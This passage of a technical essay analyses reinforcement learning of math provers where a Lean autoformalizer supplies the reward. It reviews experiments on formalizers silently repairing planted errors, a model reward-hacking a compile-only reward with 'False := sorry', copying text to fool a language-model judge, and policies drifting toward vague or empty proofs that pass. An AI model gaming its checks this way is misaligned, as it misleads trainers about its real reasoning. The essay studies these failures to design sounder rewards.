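One of its examples is an arithmetic sequence with a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11. The informal proof takes four steps to find the common difference, d = 3, and then uses it to show that a₅ = 17. A version of the pipeline with access to all earlier facts proved those four steps, so the Lean file contains every step of the informal proof. But it proved the conclusion from the given conditions and the formula a₅ = a₁ + 4d, without using the four steps. This shortcut exists because a₅ = 2a₃ − a₁, whatever d is.

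Developers can instruct the formalizer not to take these shortcuts. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026) require the Lean proof to use induction, contradiction and case splits where the informal proof does, and to use the same intermediate lemmas. The formalizer may use tactics such as `simp` and `linarith` to finish a step that the informal proof also treats as routine, but it may not replace the argument with a brute-force calculation or a library lemma that already states the theorem.

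Under these rules, a false lemma should make translation fail, because the file must include the lemma and prove it. Lean can enforce only the proof requirement. Checking that the lemma is included requires comparing the file with the informal proof, so a model could leave the lemma out and still produce a file that Lean accepts.

### Clues in the surrounding text

Even without error messages or powerful tactics, a formalizer can often correct a wrong step by using the steps around it. In Gui and colleagues' example, the false equation 2x = 16 comes between 2x + 3 = 17 and x = 7, either of which is enough to show that 16 should be 14. Language models generate text that is likely in its context, and here 14 is far more likely than 16.

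Gui and colleagues call a formalizer biased if it replaces what the informal proof says with its own inference. They suggest that training may teach models to fill in plausible content from the formal statement, the rest of the proof, and patterns in well-formed proofs. Another of their examples starts from (x − 3)² ≥ 0 and concludes that x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1. When they change the final sign to ≤, the preceding reason still supports ≥.

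The theorem also gives the formalizer clues. Gui and colleagues turn calculation problems into theorems by adding the known answer in the form "Show that it is X", so the formalizer has the correct answer even if the argument reaches a different one.

Their experiment also suggests that these clues can cause repairs without a feedback loop. They took one output per input and recorded whether it contained the changed value or the original, regardless of whether Lean accepted it. The models often restored the original value, even though most of them had received no Lean errors that could have prompted the change. The experiment measured translation and did not involve a reward.

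Developers can't simply remove the context, because accurate translation depends on it. For example, earlier lines may establish that k is an integer, and later lines may show that a minus sign is a typo. But a formalizer can use the same information to correct a genuine mistake.

### An experiment that rewarded compilation alone

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested what a translator learns if its reward depends only on Lean. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to translate theorem statements into Lean, with each translation ending in `sorry`. The full reward was 1 if Lean accepted the translation and another language model judged that it matched the original, and 0 otherwise. They then repeated the training, removing one check at a time.

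With only Lean's check, the model quickly learned to produce the same simple statement regardless of the problem:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

This states that a contradiction holds, but Lean accepts it because `sorry` can stand in for any proof, even an impossible one. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, all of the model's outputs passed Lean's check, but none matched the original problem.

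When only the language model judge's verdict counted, the formalizer copied English text from the problem into its answers. The judge accepted 74.66% of these, but only 0.27% were valid Lean. Training with both checks raised the share of outputs that passed both from 4.04% to 26.15%. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) later used a similar setup in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* and also found that a model exploited a reward for compilation alone.

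These results show that Lean's acceptance gives a translator no incentive to stay close to its source. They are weaker evidence about proofs, because the statements in Huang and colleagues' experiment had no proofs to translate. A pipeline that required complete proofs would reject `False := sorry`. If it also fixed the theorem statement in advance, the translator could not substitute an easier theorem. The translator could still earn the reward with a different proof from the one it was given, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether training leads it to do so.

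### Ordinary repair and learned exploitation

Huang and colleagues trained the formalizer rather than a policy. A formalizer that stays fixed while a policy trains isn't being optimized for reward, but it can still repair flawed proofs from the first day of training, even if the policy does nothing except make mistakes.

Exploitation would occur if the policy drifted during training towards the kinds of flawed proof that the formalizer repairs most easily. An explicit false equation might survive translation and cause Lean to reject the file, whereas a vague phrase such as "clearly divisible by 8" lets the formalizer supply its own argument. If a group of attempts contains both kinds of proof and only the vague one passes, GRPO makes the vague one more likely. This could happen even if the policy had no information about the formalizer.

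So far, the evidence is for ordinary repair. Gui et al. and Cornish et al. tested fixed formalizers on deliberately altered text, and neither group trained a policy on the results. The closest evidence for exploitation is Tan's experiment with Dafny, which didn't involve a translator.

Before training begins, a trainer can test the formalizer on proofs with known flaws to estimate how often it ordinarily repairs them. That estimate could become too low if the policy later learns to write flaws that the formalizer repairs easily. Training the formalizer on Lean's verdicts alongside the policy would add another risk, because the formalizer would then also earn more reward by ignoring the informal proof.

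## How repairs weaken the reward as formalizers get stronger

A formalizer that improves at Lean should get more valid proofs past the checker. But if it also repairs more invalid proofs, the reward can become a less accurate measure of the policy's reasoning. A small probability model shows when this happens.

### A model of the reward

Three quantities describe the pipeline at one moment in training:

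- q is the share of the policy's proofs that are valid, by whatever standard the trainer has chosen.
- t is the chance that a valid proof passes, meaning that the formalizer produces a file Lean accepts.
- s is the chance that an invalid proof passes. If the formal statement is correct, every such pass involves a silent repair.

A share qt of all proofs are valid and pass, and a share (1 − q)s are invalid and pass. Therefore:

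valid share of rewarded proofs = qt / (qt + (1 − q)s).

The reward is 1 or 0, so the average reward is t for valid proofs and s for invalid ones. Valid proofs therefore have an average advantage of t − s.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the policy writes 1,000 proofs, of which 300 are valid (q = 0.3). A weak formalizer with t = 0.40 and s = 0.02 passes 120 valid proofs and 14 invalid ones, so 90% of the rewarded proofs are valid. A strong formalizer with t = 0.95 and s = 0.80 passes 285 valid proofs and 560 invalid ones, so only 34% of the rewarded proofs are valid, barely above the 30% that random rewards would give.

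The strong formalizer handles valid proofs better, but it gives them much less advantage over invalid ones. A valid proof is 20 times as likely to pass as an invalid one with the weak formalizer, but only 1.2 times as likely with the strong one.

### The signal after group normalization

GRPO scales the gap t − s by the standard deviation of the rewards. Over many attempts, the average reward is m = qt + (1 − q)s and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). The average gap between the advantages of valid and invalid proofs is then:

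signal = (t − s) / √(m(1 − m)).

This ratio is 0.38 / 0.34, or about 1.1, for the weak formalizer and 0.15 / 0.36, or about 0.4, for the strong one. The table also includes an intermediate case and the limit in which valid and invalid proofs pass equally often.

| Formalizer (q = 0.3) | t | s | Valid share of rewarded proofs | t − s | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.38 | 1.1 |
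| Stronger, with few repairs | 0.80 | 0.10 | 77% | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Strong, with many repairs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Any formalizer with t = s | t | t | 30% | 0 | 0 |

When t = s, a pass says nothing about whether the informal proof was valid.

Variants of GRPO don't avoid the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which leaves the raw gap t − s. DAPO discards groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, since they provide no training signal. With independent attempts in groups of eight, the strong formalizer would pass all eight in about 26% of groups and the weak one would fail all eight in about 32%, so DAPO would discard slightly more of the training data with the weak formalizer.

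### When a stronger formalizer does harm

The intermediate row of the table shows that an upgrade can increase the share of flawed proofs among those rewarded and still improve training. The valid share falls from 90% to 77% because s grows fivefold while t only doubles. But the signal rises from 1.1 to 1.5 because t gains 40 percentage points and s only 8. The valid share matters most to a trainer who collects the passing proofs as examples to imitate. GRPO also learns from the proofs that fail, so it benefits from the wider gap between t and s.

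With t = 0.95 and q = 0.3, the signal stays above the weak formalizer's until s reaches about 0.40, where only half of the rewarded proofs are valid. A stronger formalizer therefore weakens GRPO's signal only if it repairs enough additional flawed proofs to outweigh the benefit of rejecting fewer valid ones.

The type of problem also limits the damage. If the formal statement is a correct translation, a formalizer can repair a proof only when the theorem is true. On problems that ask for an answer, a wrong answer produces a false theorem, so Lean will reject any repaired proof. False-positive rewards therefore go only to solutions that reach a correct conclusion through flawed reasoning.

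Suppose that 300 of 1,000 attempts are valid, 200 reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and 500 reach a wrong answer. The strong formalizer passes 285 of the valid attempts and 160 of those with bad reasoning, so 64% of the rewarded attempts are valid. Its signal is about 1.5, against 1.2 for the weak formalizer on the same problems. But much of this signal comes from separating right answers from wrong ones, which a trainer with an answer key could do without Lean. Among attempts with the right answer, the gap between the pass rates for valid and invalid reasoning is still 0.15. When the task is to prove a known theorem, there are no wrong answers to filter out, so the formalizer may repair any invalid proof.

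The strong formalizer's average pass rates of 0.95 for valid proofs and 0.80 for invalid ones could arise if every theorem had those rates. They could also arise if the formalizer proved 80% of the theorems regardless of the informal proof, and on the remaining 20% passed three-quarters of the valid proofs and none of the invalid ones. In the second case, every attempt at the easy 80% passes, so GRPO learns nothing from those theorems. On the hard 20%, the signal is about 1.8 and only valid proofs are rewarded, so the policy would not learn to write invalid ones.

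*MechMath* (2026) gives a small example of this unevenness in a system that searches for Lean proofs. On four Putnam competition problems, having an informal proof reduced the work overall, but only one problem became unsolvable without it. The system also has a fast proving step that skips the informal proof, because simple theorems may not need one. The experiment measured proving success but did not test whether a flawed informal proof would help as much as a sound one.

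### If repairs were random

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of GRPO with an unreliable checker, which applies to any task with right and wrong answers. Its central quantity is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, known in statistics as Youden's index, or J. Here J = t − s, and the paper's formula for the gap in advantages is the signal computed above.

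They model the policy as choosing among a few recurring ways to answer a problem. In the simplest version, with one valid way and one invalid way, the share of valid answers changes as follows:

rate of change of q = η × (t − s)/σ × q²(1 − q)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Every factor except t − s is positive, so the sign of t − s decides the direction of learning. Valid answers eventually take over if t > s, and invalid answers take over if t < s. If t = s, the policy drifts without direction.

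This result challenges the concern about strong formalizers. The strong formalizer in the worked example still has t − s = 0.15, which is above the threshold. By the equation, the policy would at first learn a little over a third as fast as with the weak formalizer, but it would eventually reach the same result. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that extra computation can make up for a poor checker.

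The researchers tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They based the reward on unit tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with accurate rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1.

Another comparison resembles the choice between a weak and a strong formalizer. Both conditions had J = 0.3. In one, the checker accepted 30% of correct programs and no wrong ones (t = 0.30, s = 0). In the other, it accepted every correct program and 70% of wrong ones (t = 1, s = 0.70). The strict checker led to 16.0% accuracy and the lenient one to 14.6%.

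The signal formula helps explain this difference. At the model's starting accuracy, the strict checker's signal is about 1.6 and the lenient checker's is about 0.7, because the strict checker's rewards vary less. Once more than half of the answers are correct, the lenient checker has the stronger signal. For the same gap between t and s, false-positive rewards therefore weaken the signal more on hard problems, where valid proofs are rare.

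The prediction that errors affect only speed holds only if the policy sometimes finds a valid answer, training continues long enough, and there is no KL penalty (a common addition that keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour). Rad and colleagues find that with such a penalty, training settles at a mixture of valid and invalid answers, and a smaller J leaves more invalid ones.

Experiments have also cast doubt on the prediction. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports tests of two small models on grade-school word problems, again using artificial errors in a live reward. The errors lowered accuracy, and many more attempts per problem did not eliminate the loss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of unreliable rewards and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but can lower final accuracy when the training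 budget is fixed. The effect also varies by model. In one experiment they review, a Qwen model reached 72.0% accuracy when the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was 0.4.

A trainer who knows t and s can try to correct for the errors by replacing the reward r with (r − s)/(t − s), which gives valid proofs an average reward of 1 and invalid proofs an average of 0. For the strong formalizer, however, the corrected reward would be about 1.3 for a pass and −5.3 for a failure, so a few chance failures could dominate an update. GRPO's normalization would also cancel the correction, because it removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Methods of this kind therefore apply the correction after normalization.

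*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a small calibration set. It assumes that t is greater than s and that errors are random given whether an answer is correct. The correction adjusts for the average number of false-positive rewards, but it cannot identify which passing proofs the formalizer repaired.

### Why repairs are probably systematic

Whether a formalizer repairs a proof depends on the theorem, the kind of flaw and the wording around it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors of this sort systematic, meaning that they depend on features of the problem or answer. The policy can learn to produce those features, and as it does, s changes during training. The policy cannot influence random errors, which are equally likely for every invalid answer.

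Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a live reward with deliberate errors. One faulty checker also rewarded wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting almost every answer, and learning stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker. A policy whose flawed proofs nearly all pass after repair could stall in the same way.

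Other checkers rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". Egashira and colleagues examined the answers to explain the difference and found that the model added "Certainly" to mostly sound arithmetic, but when rewarded for "python" it wrote imitation code followed by a made-up result.

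They explain the difference by a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which they calculate by scoring every answer with an accurate checker, computing the GRPO advantages, and averaging them over the answers that contain the trigger. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive average tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average usually faded away. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome well, since a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results.

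The same mechanism can make the threshold in Rad and colleagues' theory fail. For example, half of the invalid proofs given to the strong formalizer might contain an explicit false equation and pass 62% of the time, while the other half are vague and pass 98% of the time. The average is still s = 0.80, and valid proofs still pass 95% of the time, so t − s is still 0.15.

| Kind of proof | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Average GRPO advantage |
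|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30% | 0.95 | +0.29 |
| Invalid, with a false equation | 35% | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| Invalid and vague | 35% | 0.98 | +0.37 |

At first, training makes explicit errors rarer and valid proofs more common, so it appears to work, but vague proofs increase even more. As explicit errors disappear, s rises towards 0.98 and passes t, and the reward begins to favour invalid proofs over valid ones, though the trainer would see only a rising pass rate.

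Gupta and Joshi find no theory for errors that depend on the answer in this way under group-relative training. Evidence is mixed on whether policies find such errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak unit tests that accepted some wrong programs, an error that arose naturally rather than being planted. In three model families, training did not increase the share of reward going to these programs. However, close to half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks identifiable in advance. The reward can therefore look acceptable on average but be unreliable on particular problems.

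### Rewarding a useful hint

If the formalizer can repair proofs, GRPO raises the probability of whatever text helps the formalizer produce a passing file. The policy's proof then works as a hint. Some systems use informal proofs as hints by design. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a language model turns an informal proof into a formal outline, and an automated prover fills in the missing steps. *ProofCompass* (2025) reports that a specialized prover solved more problems in 32 attempts with informal proofs from a language model than in 128 attempts without them.

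A hint can be useful without being a valid proof. It might name the right lemma but justify it badly, or suggest induction but get the inductive step wrong. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gave four models hints that identified a relevant theorem or strategy, such as the optional stopping theorem for a problem about random walks. These hints, which contained no proof, raised the success rates of two general-purpose models but substantially lowered those of two specialized provers. The experiment measured theorem proving, not a reward, but it suggests that the same policy would learn different habits if trained with different formalizers.

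If the formalizer benefits from hints, the policy might learn to name a promising theorem and omit the argument. If informal guidance hinders the formalizer, the policy might learn to write as little as possible. In either case, vague and short proofs also contain fewer explicit errors for Lean to reject.

Gupta and Joshi describe a related failure with language models as judges. In their experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. A formalizer that proves the theorem by itself would also reward an empty proof, although no experiment described here has trained a policy against such a formalizer.

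This pressure can have more effect on hard theorems. If only 5% of the policy's proofs of a theorem are valid, about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain no valid proof. When s is 0.02, only about 15% of those groups contain any pass, and the rest provide no learning signal. When s is 0.80, about 83% contain both passes and failures, and GRPO reinforces some invalid proofs at the expense of others. These updates would cancel out over time if repairs were random, but if repairs depend on the text, the policy learns which flaws the formalizer can repair.

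### The case for stronger formalizers

Weak formalizers also damage the reward by rejecting valid proofs. In *ProofFlow*'s tests, its best configuration produced a complete proof that passed Lean's syntax check for only 37.5% of the inputs, and the formalizer was the main source of failure. A reward with such a low t gives no credit for most of the policy's valid proofs.

These rejections can be systematic too. Gui and colleagues had language models reword problems and proofs without changing the mathematics. On miniF2F, this raised one prover's share of fully correct translations from 1.2% to as much as 12.7%. They measured translation, but a reward based on that prover would favour some writing styles regardless of whether the proof was valid. Egashira and colleagues observed an extreme version in training. When their checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to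 answer in Chinese. It still learned arithmetic, a much better outcome than the collapse they saw with some false-positive rewards.

Skill at proving theorems is also separable from the tendency to repair proofs. The rate s is the chance that the formalizer can repair an invalid proof, multiplied by the chance that it does so when it can. Suppose a strong formalizer could repair 95% of invalid proofs but follows an instruction to preserve errors in 19 cases out of 20. Then s is about 0.05. If t stays at 0.95, then 90% of rewarded proofs are valid, the same share as with the weak formalizer. More than twice as many valid proofs earn the reward, however, and the signal rises to about 1.9.

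Mao and colleagues show how proving skill can help expose errors. Their system, Pistis, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to turn each sentence of a proof into a formal claim, and a human expert or another model checks the match. The system then has to prove the claims in order, while a script prevents it from changing them. If it can't prove a claim, it can try to disprove it. In one AI-written proof about isosceles triangles, it proved that an angle described as a right angle was not one. A stronger prover should complete more valid steps and find more such refutations. But it could also prove a true claim that was badly justified in the original proof, so locking the claims in advance does not prevent every repair.

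Instructions alone have been less reliable. Guo and colleagues told their tutoring system to preserve students' errors, but experts still judged that it handled 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully. A common cause was the compiler feedback loop, which corrected small mistakes such as a missing transpose. Gui and colleagues found that ProofBridge preserved planted errors much more often than the prover it was trained from, which suggests that training can make a formalizer more faithful. Gui and colleagues' prompts asked for Lean that compiles, and they leave open how much it would help to prompt or train a formalizer explicitly to preserve errors.

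## Experiments with planted errors and missing proofs

Researchers can test whether a formalizer repairs proofs by planting a known error in an informal proof and looking for it in the Lean version. They can also remove the informal proof and see whether the system still finds a proof that Lean accepts. Gui and colleagues planted errors on a large scale, while two smaller experiments removed the informal proof or added hints. All three measured translation or theorem proving, and none used the result as a reward.

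### How the planted errors work

Gui and colleagues took problems with informal proofs from miniF2F and from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. They made 2,637 copies, each edited in one place. Of these edits, 1,595 are in the proof and 1,042 are in the theorem statement.

A language model marked the places where an edit was possible, and a fixed rule then made the change. The rule changed whole numbers up to 10 by 1 to 3 and replaced symbols with their opposites, such as ≤ with ≥ and + with −. A deletion removed the reason for a step but kept its conclusion. Gui and colleagues deleted only reasons that had mathematical content, such as a calculation or the use of a theorem.

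| Edit | Original proof | Edited proof | Faithful Lean | Reverted Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Rewrite 4 as 2² | Rewrite 4 as 5² | `4 = 5 ^ 2` | `4 = 2 ^ 2` |
| Symbol | (x − 3)² ≥ 0, so x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1 | (x − 3)² ≥ 0, so x² − 6x + 10 ≤ 1 | States the claim with ≤ | States the claim with ≥ |
| Deletion | (x − 3)² ≥ 0, so x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1 | x² − 6x + 10 ≥ 1 | Leaves the claim as `sorry` or assumes it | Supplies a proof of the claim |

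The number and symbol edits come from the study, and the deletion is a hypothetical one based on the same inequality.

Seven models translated the edited proofs. Four were small theorem provers with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: two Kimina models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2. The others were Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from February 2026, and two systems built for translating proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the outputs and gave each one a label:

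- **Faithful** means that the Lean keeps the edit. After a deletion, it means that the claim is still unproved or that the Lean simply assumes it.
- **Reverted** means that the Lean has the original number or symbol, or that it supplies a proof for the claim that lost its reason.
- **Unclear** means that the judge could not find the edited part of the argument in the Lean.

The *faithful rate* is the share of faithful outputs among those that are either faithful or reverted, excluding unclear ones.

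### Changed numbers and symbols

When the edit changed a number or symbol in the proof, the four provers and Gemini averaged a faithful rate of 6.3%, compared with 41.8% for ProofBridge and 26.1% for ProofFlow. So even these two systems, which were designed for this task, restored the original in more than half of the cases the judge could classify. For example, when ProofBridge was told to rewrite 4 as 5², it wrote 2².

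These rates exclude unclear outputs, which outnumbered clear ones for most models. In one problem, the edit changed 49 to 48, but a model's file contained neither number, and its entire proof was `norm_num`, a tactic that carries out arithmetic. Such an output doesn't count as reverted, but a reward based on whether Lean accepts the proof would treat it like any other passing proof.

The next table therefore includes all 1,274 number and symbol edits in proofs. The first three result columns are totals of the counts that Gui and colleagues publish for each collection and type of edit.

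| Model | Kept the edit | Restored the original | Unclear | Average faithful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina 1.7B | 10 | 154 | 1,110 | 6.1% |
| Kimina 8B | 15 | 342 | 917 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 43 | 530 | 701 | 7.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 43 | 535 | 696 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 292 | 965 | 5.7% |
| ProofBridge | 254 | 359 | 661 | 41.8% |
| ProofFlow | 254 | 748 | 272 | 26.1% |

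By this count, ProofBridge and ProofFlow are tied, with each keeping the edit in 254 outputs, or about 20%. ProofFlow has the lower faithful rate because it translates a proof step by step, which leaves more of the argument visible in the Lean. The judge could therefore see more of its reversions. A formalizer whose proofs hide steps inside powerful tactics can get a higher faithful rate than one that writes everything out.

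### Deleted justifications

Models also often rebuilt the reasoning that Gui and colleagues had deleted. They supplied a proof for the claim left without a justification in 57% to 86% of classifiable outputs on miniF2F and 40% to 72% on MATH-500.

ProofBridge rebuilt missing proofs most often on both collections, even though it had the best faithful rate for wrong numbers and symbols. How well a formalizer preserves visible errors is therefore a poor guide to how it treats gaps. ProofBridge may rebuild proofs partly because it was trained on complete formal proofs, which contain no unproved claims.

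The deletion label is strict, since any tactic written for the claim counts, even one that would fail in Lean. A reader could probably have supplied some of the deleted reasons at once. The rebuilding rates therefore probably overstate how often the models filled gaps for which a policy should lose its reward.

### Changes to the theorem

Every model kept number and symbol edits more often in theorem statements than in proofs. On miniF2F, ProofBridge kept 79% of the number edits in statements and 39% of those in proofs. This fits the explanation that a formalizer uses the theorem as a guide to what the proof should contain.

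Gemini followed statement edits far less than the other models did. It restored the original theorem in 73% to 86% of the classifiable outputs, which Gui and colleagues attribute to a strong tendency to recall or re-derive the original problem. As a result, Lean accepted 46.3% of Gemini's files after number edits to miniF2F statements, the same share as for the unedited problems. The smaller Kimina model's pass rate fell from 38.5% to 23.8%, as expected if some of the edited theorems were false and the model tried to prove them.

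A pipeline can guard against this fault by setting the formal statement in advance or by comparing it with the input. When Gui and colleagues had a language model make this comparison, the share of Gemini's theorems that matched the input fell from 82% to 28% after the number edits. Neither safeguard would catch an autoformalizer that restores a number in the proof, because the theorem doesn't change.

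### Whether stronger models revert more

Gemini was the strongest model overall at translating unedited problems, but its faithful rate for edits in proofs was 5.7%, within the small provers' range of 4.9% to 7.8%. This gives no sign that stronger models are more or less likely to restore the original number. All five rates are close to zero, though, so a difference would be hard to detect.

The two Kimina models seem to offer a closer comparison. The smaller model kept 10 of 164 classifiable edits to numbers and symbols, and the larger kept 15 of 357, which is too few to tell whether the models differ. They appear to differ greatly on deletions. On miniF2F, the smaller model left the gap open in 42.6% of classifiable outputs and the larger in 18.5%.

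Most of that difference comes from empty proofs. The smaller model often wrote the theorem and nothing after it, and the judge labelled these outputs faithful because an empty proof gives no reason for the claim. Of the smaller model's 63 faithful outputs across both collections, 40 were empty. Without the empty outputs, the miniF2F rates are 12.9% for the smaller model and 9.6% for the larger, and the MATH-500 rates are 39.6% and 32.4%.

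Lean would reject an empty proof, which would prevent a false-positive reward but also deny the reward to a valid informal proof. The smaller model thus appears faithful mostly because of its empty proofs. The rest of the gap between the two models could also come from their training, since the smaller one learned by reinforcement learning and the larger by imitating another model.

Strength could still matter in a way the labels don't capture. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to help evaluate written proofs, points out that a strong prover may prove a coarser claim and pass over a local error. Measuring this effect requires knowing which files Lean accepted.

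### From reversions to rewards

Gui and colleagues labelled outputs whether or not Lean accepted them, so a reversion rate is not a false-positive reward rate. A model may restore the right number but still fail Lean's check because it misspells a theorem's name. A faithful output can also pass if the edited proof is still valid, if an edited premise contradicts another so that anything follows, or if the model leaves the affected step as `sorry`, which the study's Lean check allowed.

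The paper reports the labels and Lean's verdicts separately, without counting how many outputs received each combination of the two. The authors' released data should make a direct count possible, and the published totals already give a minimum. On miniF2F, Gui and colleagues edited a number in 241 proofs. Lean accepted 117 of Gemini's translations of these proofs. Only 3 of all Gemini's translations, accepted or not, kept the edited number, so at least 114 of the accepted ones lost it. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each model.

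| Model | Pass rate, original proofs | Pass rate, edited proofs | Accepted files, edited proofs | Files that kept the edit | Accepted files without the edit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina 1.7B | 38.5% | 42.7% | 103 | 3 | 100 |
| Kimina 8B | 44.7% | 41.9% | 101 | 4 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 5.7% | 18.3% | 44 | 10 | 34 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 9.8% | 13.3% | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.3% | 48.5% | 117 | 3 | 114 |
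| ProofBridge | 37.3% | 36.1% | 87 | 56 | 31 |
| ProofFlow | 26.6% | 17.4% | 42 | 63 | 0 |

Planting a wrong number in the proof barely changed Gemini's pass rate in Lean, which rose slightly on miniF2F and went from 58.0% to 57.9% on MATH-500. If every edit had made its proof invalid, Gemini's pass rates for valid and invalid proofs would be nearly equal, and a reward based on them would give almost no information about whether a proof is valid. ProofFlow's pass rate fell, as a reward designer would want, by about a third on miniF2F and by more than a quarter on MATH-500.

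Here the stronger model does look more dangerous. Gemini and the Goedel prover restored numbers at similar rates, but Lean accepted far more of Gemini's files, so more of Gemini's repairs could have earned a reward. The Goedel prover's weakness was not much of a safeguard, because it also failed on about nine in ten of the original proofs.

A careful pipeline would not have rewarded some of Gemini's accepted files, because they stated the wrong theorem. The judge found the right theorem in 196 of the 241 outputs, so at least 72 outputs must have both stated the right theorem and passed Lean. At most 3 of those kept the edited number, so Gemini dropped the planted change in at least 69 of them, or 29% of all the edited proofs. A few of these 69 may contain `sorry`, which a real pipeline would reject.

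Gui and colleagues also asked the judge whether each Lean proof carried out the same logical steps as its informal proof, but this general comparison did not catch the problem either. With edited numbers, 41 of Gemini's outputs (17.0%) passed Lean and the comparisons of both theorem and proof, almost the same rate as for the originals (17.2%). At least 38 of those 41 had not kept the edited number. The judge's instructions covered overall strategy and substantive claims, and allowed one tactic to stand for several informal steps. Its verdicts matched a human reader's in 90 of 100 checks, so it was reasonably reliable at this comparison, but the comparison was too broad to reveal one wrong number.

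### Typos, retries and prompts

Many of the planted errors are closer to typos than to the mistakes a policy would make. Each edit changes only one place in the proof. An exam marker who forgives slips would pass some of the edited proofs, for example if later lines still use the original number. The share that such a marker would pass is unknown.

A policy's own mistakes often spread to later lines, so the formalizer has fewer clues to the right value and might repair them less often. But a formalizer that can prove the theorem on its own doesn't need those clues.

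The labels seem sound. For number and symbol edits, the judge had to quote the Lean code that supported its label, and an automatic check found the quoted code in the output 99.8% of the time. One of the researchers reviewed 150 labels, including some for deletions, and questioned only two.

A more serious difference is that the main experiment took one output per input, while reward pipelines often allow several attempts. In a separate test on unedited proofs in various wordings, Gui and colleagues drew eight translations from ProofBridge and kept the first that Lean accepted. The pass rate on miniF2F rose from 37.9% to 87.3%. They did not repeat this test with planted errors, where retries would also make repairs more likely.

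The prompt may also have encouraged repairs, because it specified "correct Lean 4 formalizations" that compile and did not mention errors in the input. But when Gui and colleagues had other models reword the proofs, they told those models to preserve even wrong steps, because the job was "translation, not editing". The reversion rates therefore describe formalizers given an ordinary prompt, not formalizers told to preserve errors.

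### Removing the informal proof

A system that can prove a theorem without an informal proof could also prove it when the informal proof is wrong. *MechMath* includes a small test of whether its system can work without one. The system normally writes an informal proof, checks it, translates it into Lean, and splits the parts that fail into smaller problems. For the test, the researchers removed the informal proof on the first four problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

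| Problem | Cost with informal proof | Lemmas | Cost without it | Lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $4.21 | 1 | $3.90 | 2 |
| A2 | $29.00 | 20 | Not solved | – |
| A3 | $19.50 | 9 | $23.30 | 11 |
| A4 | $10.50 | 10 | $20.50 | 44 |

The system solved three problems both with and without an informal proof. Of these, the informal proof saved the most work on A4. A reward based on the system's success could have gone to an empty proof on all three.

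With only four problems and one result for each condition, variation between runs could explain much of the pattern, perhaps including the failure on A2. The test also didn't include flawed informal proofs.

The system's instructions tell the model that writes the Lean code to trust the informal proof completely and not to introduce a fundamentally different strategy. But the researchers describe repairs as part of its normal work. In a proof from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model inserted two claims between the sixth and seventh steps of the informal proof to supply missing logic.

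During its work on A2, the system also proposed a false inequality:

(1/π) y(π − y) ≤ (2/π) y for all y between 0 and π/2.

A checking model found a counterexample at y = 0.5, where the left side is about 0.421 and the right side about 0.318, and the system went back to reorganize the proof. That is the right response for a theorem prover. In a pipeline that judges someone else's argument, a counterexample to a step in that argument would be the most useful result, and rewriting the proof would discard it.

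*MechMath* also shows that the capacity for repair depends on the model's tools as well as the model itself. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that Gui and colleagues tested. Gemini alone solved none of the twelve Putnam problems in 32 attempts at each, but it solved eleven with the system's search tools, error messages and smaller subproblems. The system also proved 242 of the 244 theorems in miniF2F. A trainer could therefore greatly increase the number of flawed proofs that a formalizer can repair by giving the same model better tools.

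### Adding a hint

Yuan and colleagues varied the informal text by adding hints to it. They built each hint from a multiple-choice question about which theorem or strategy suits a problem, together with the correct answer. The hints helped two DeepSeek models and hurt two older Goedel provers, so none of the four ignored the informal text.

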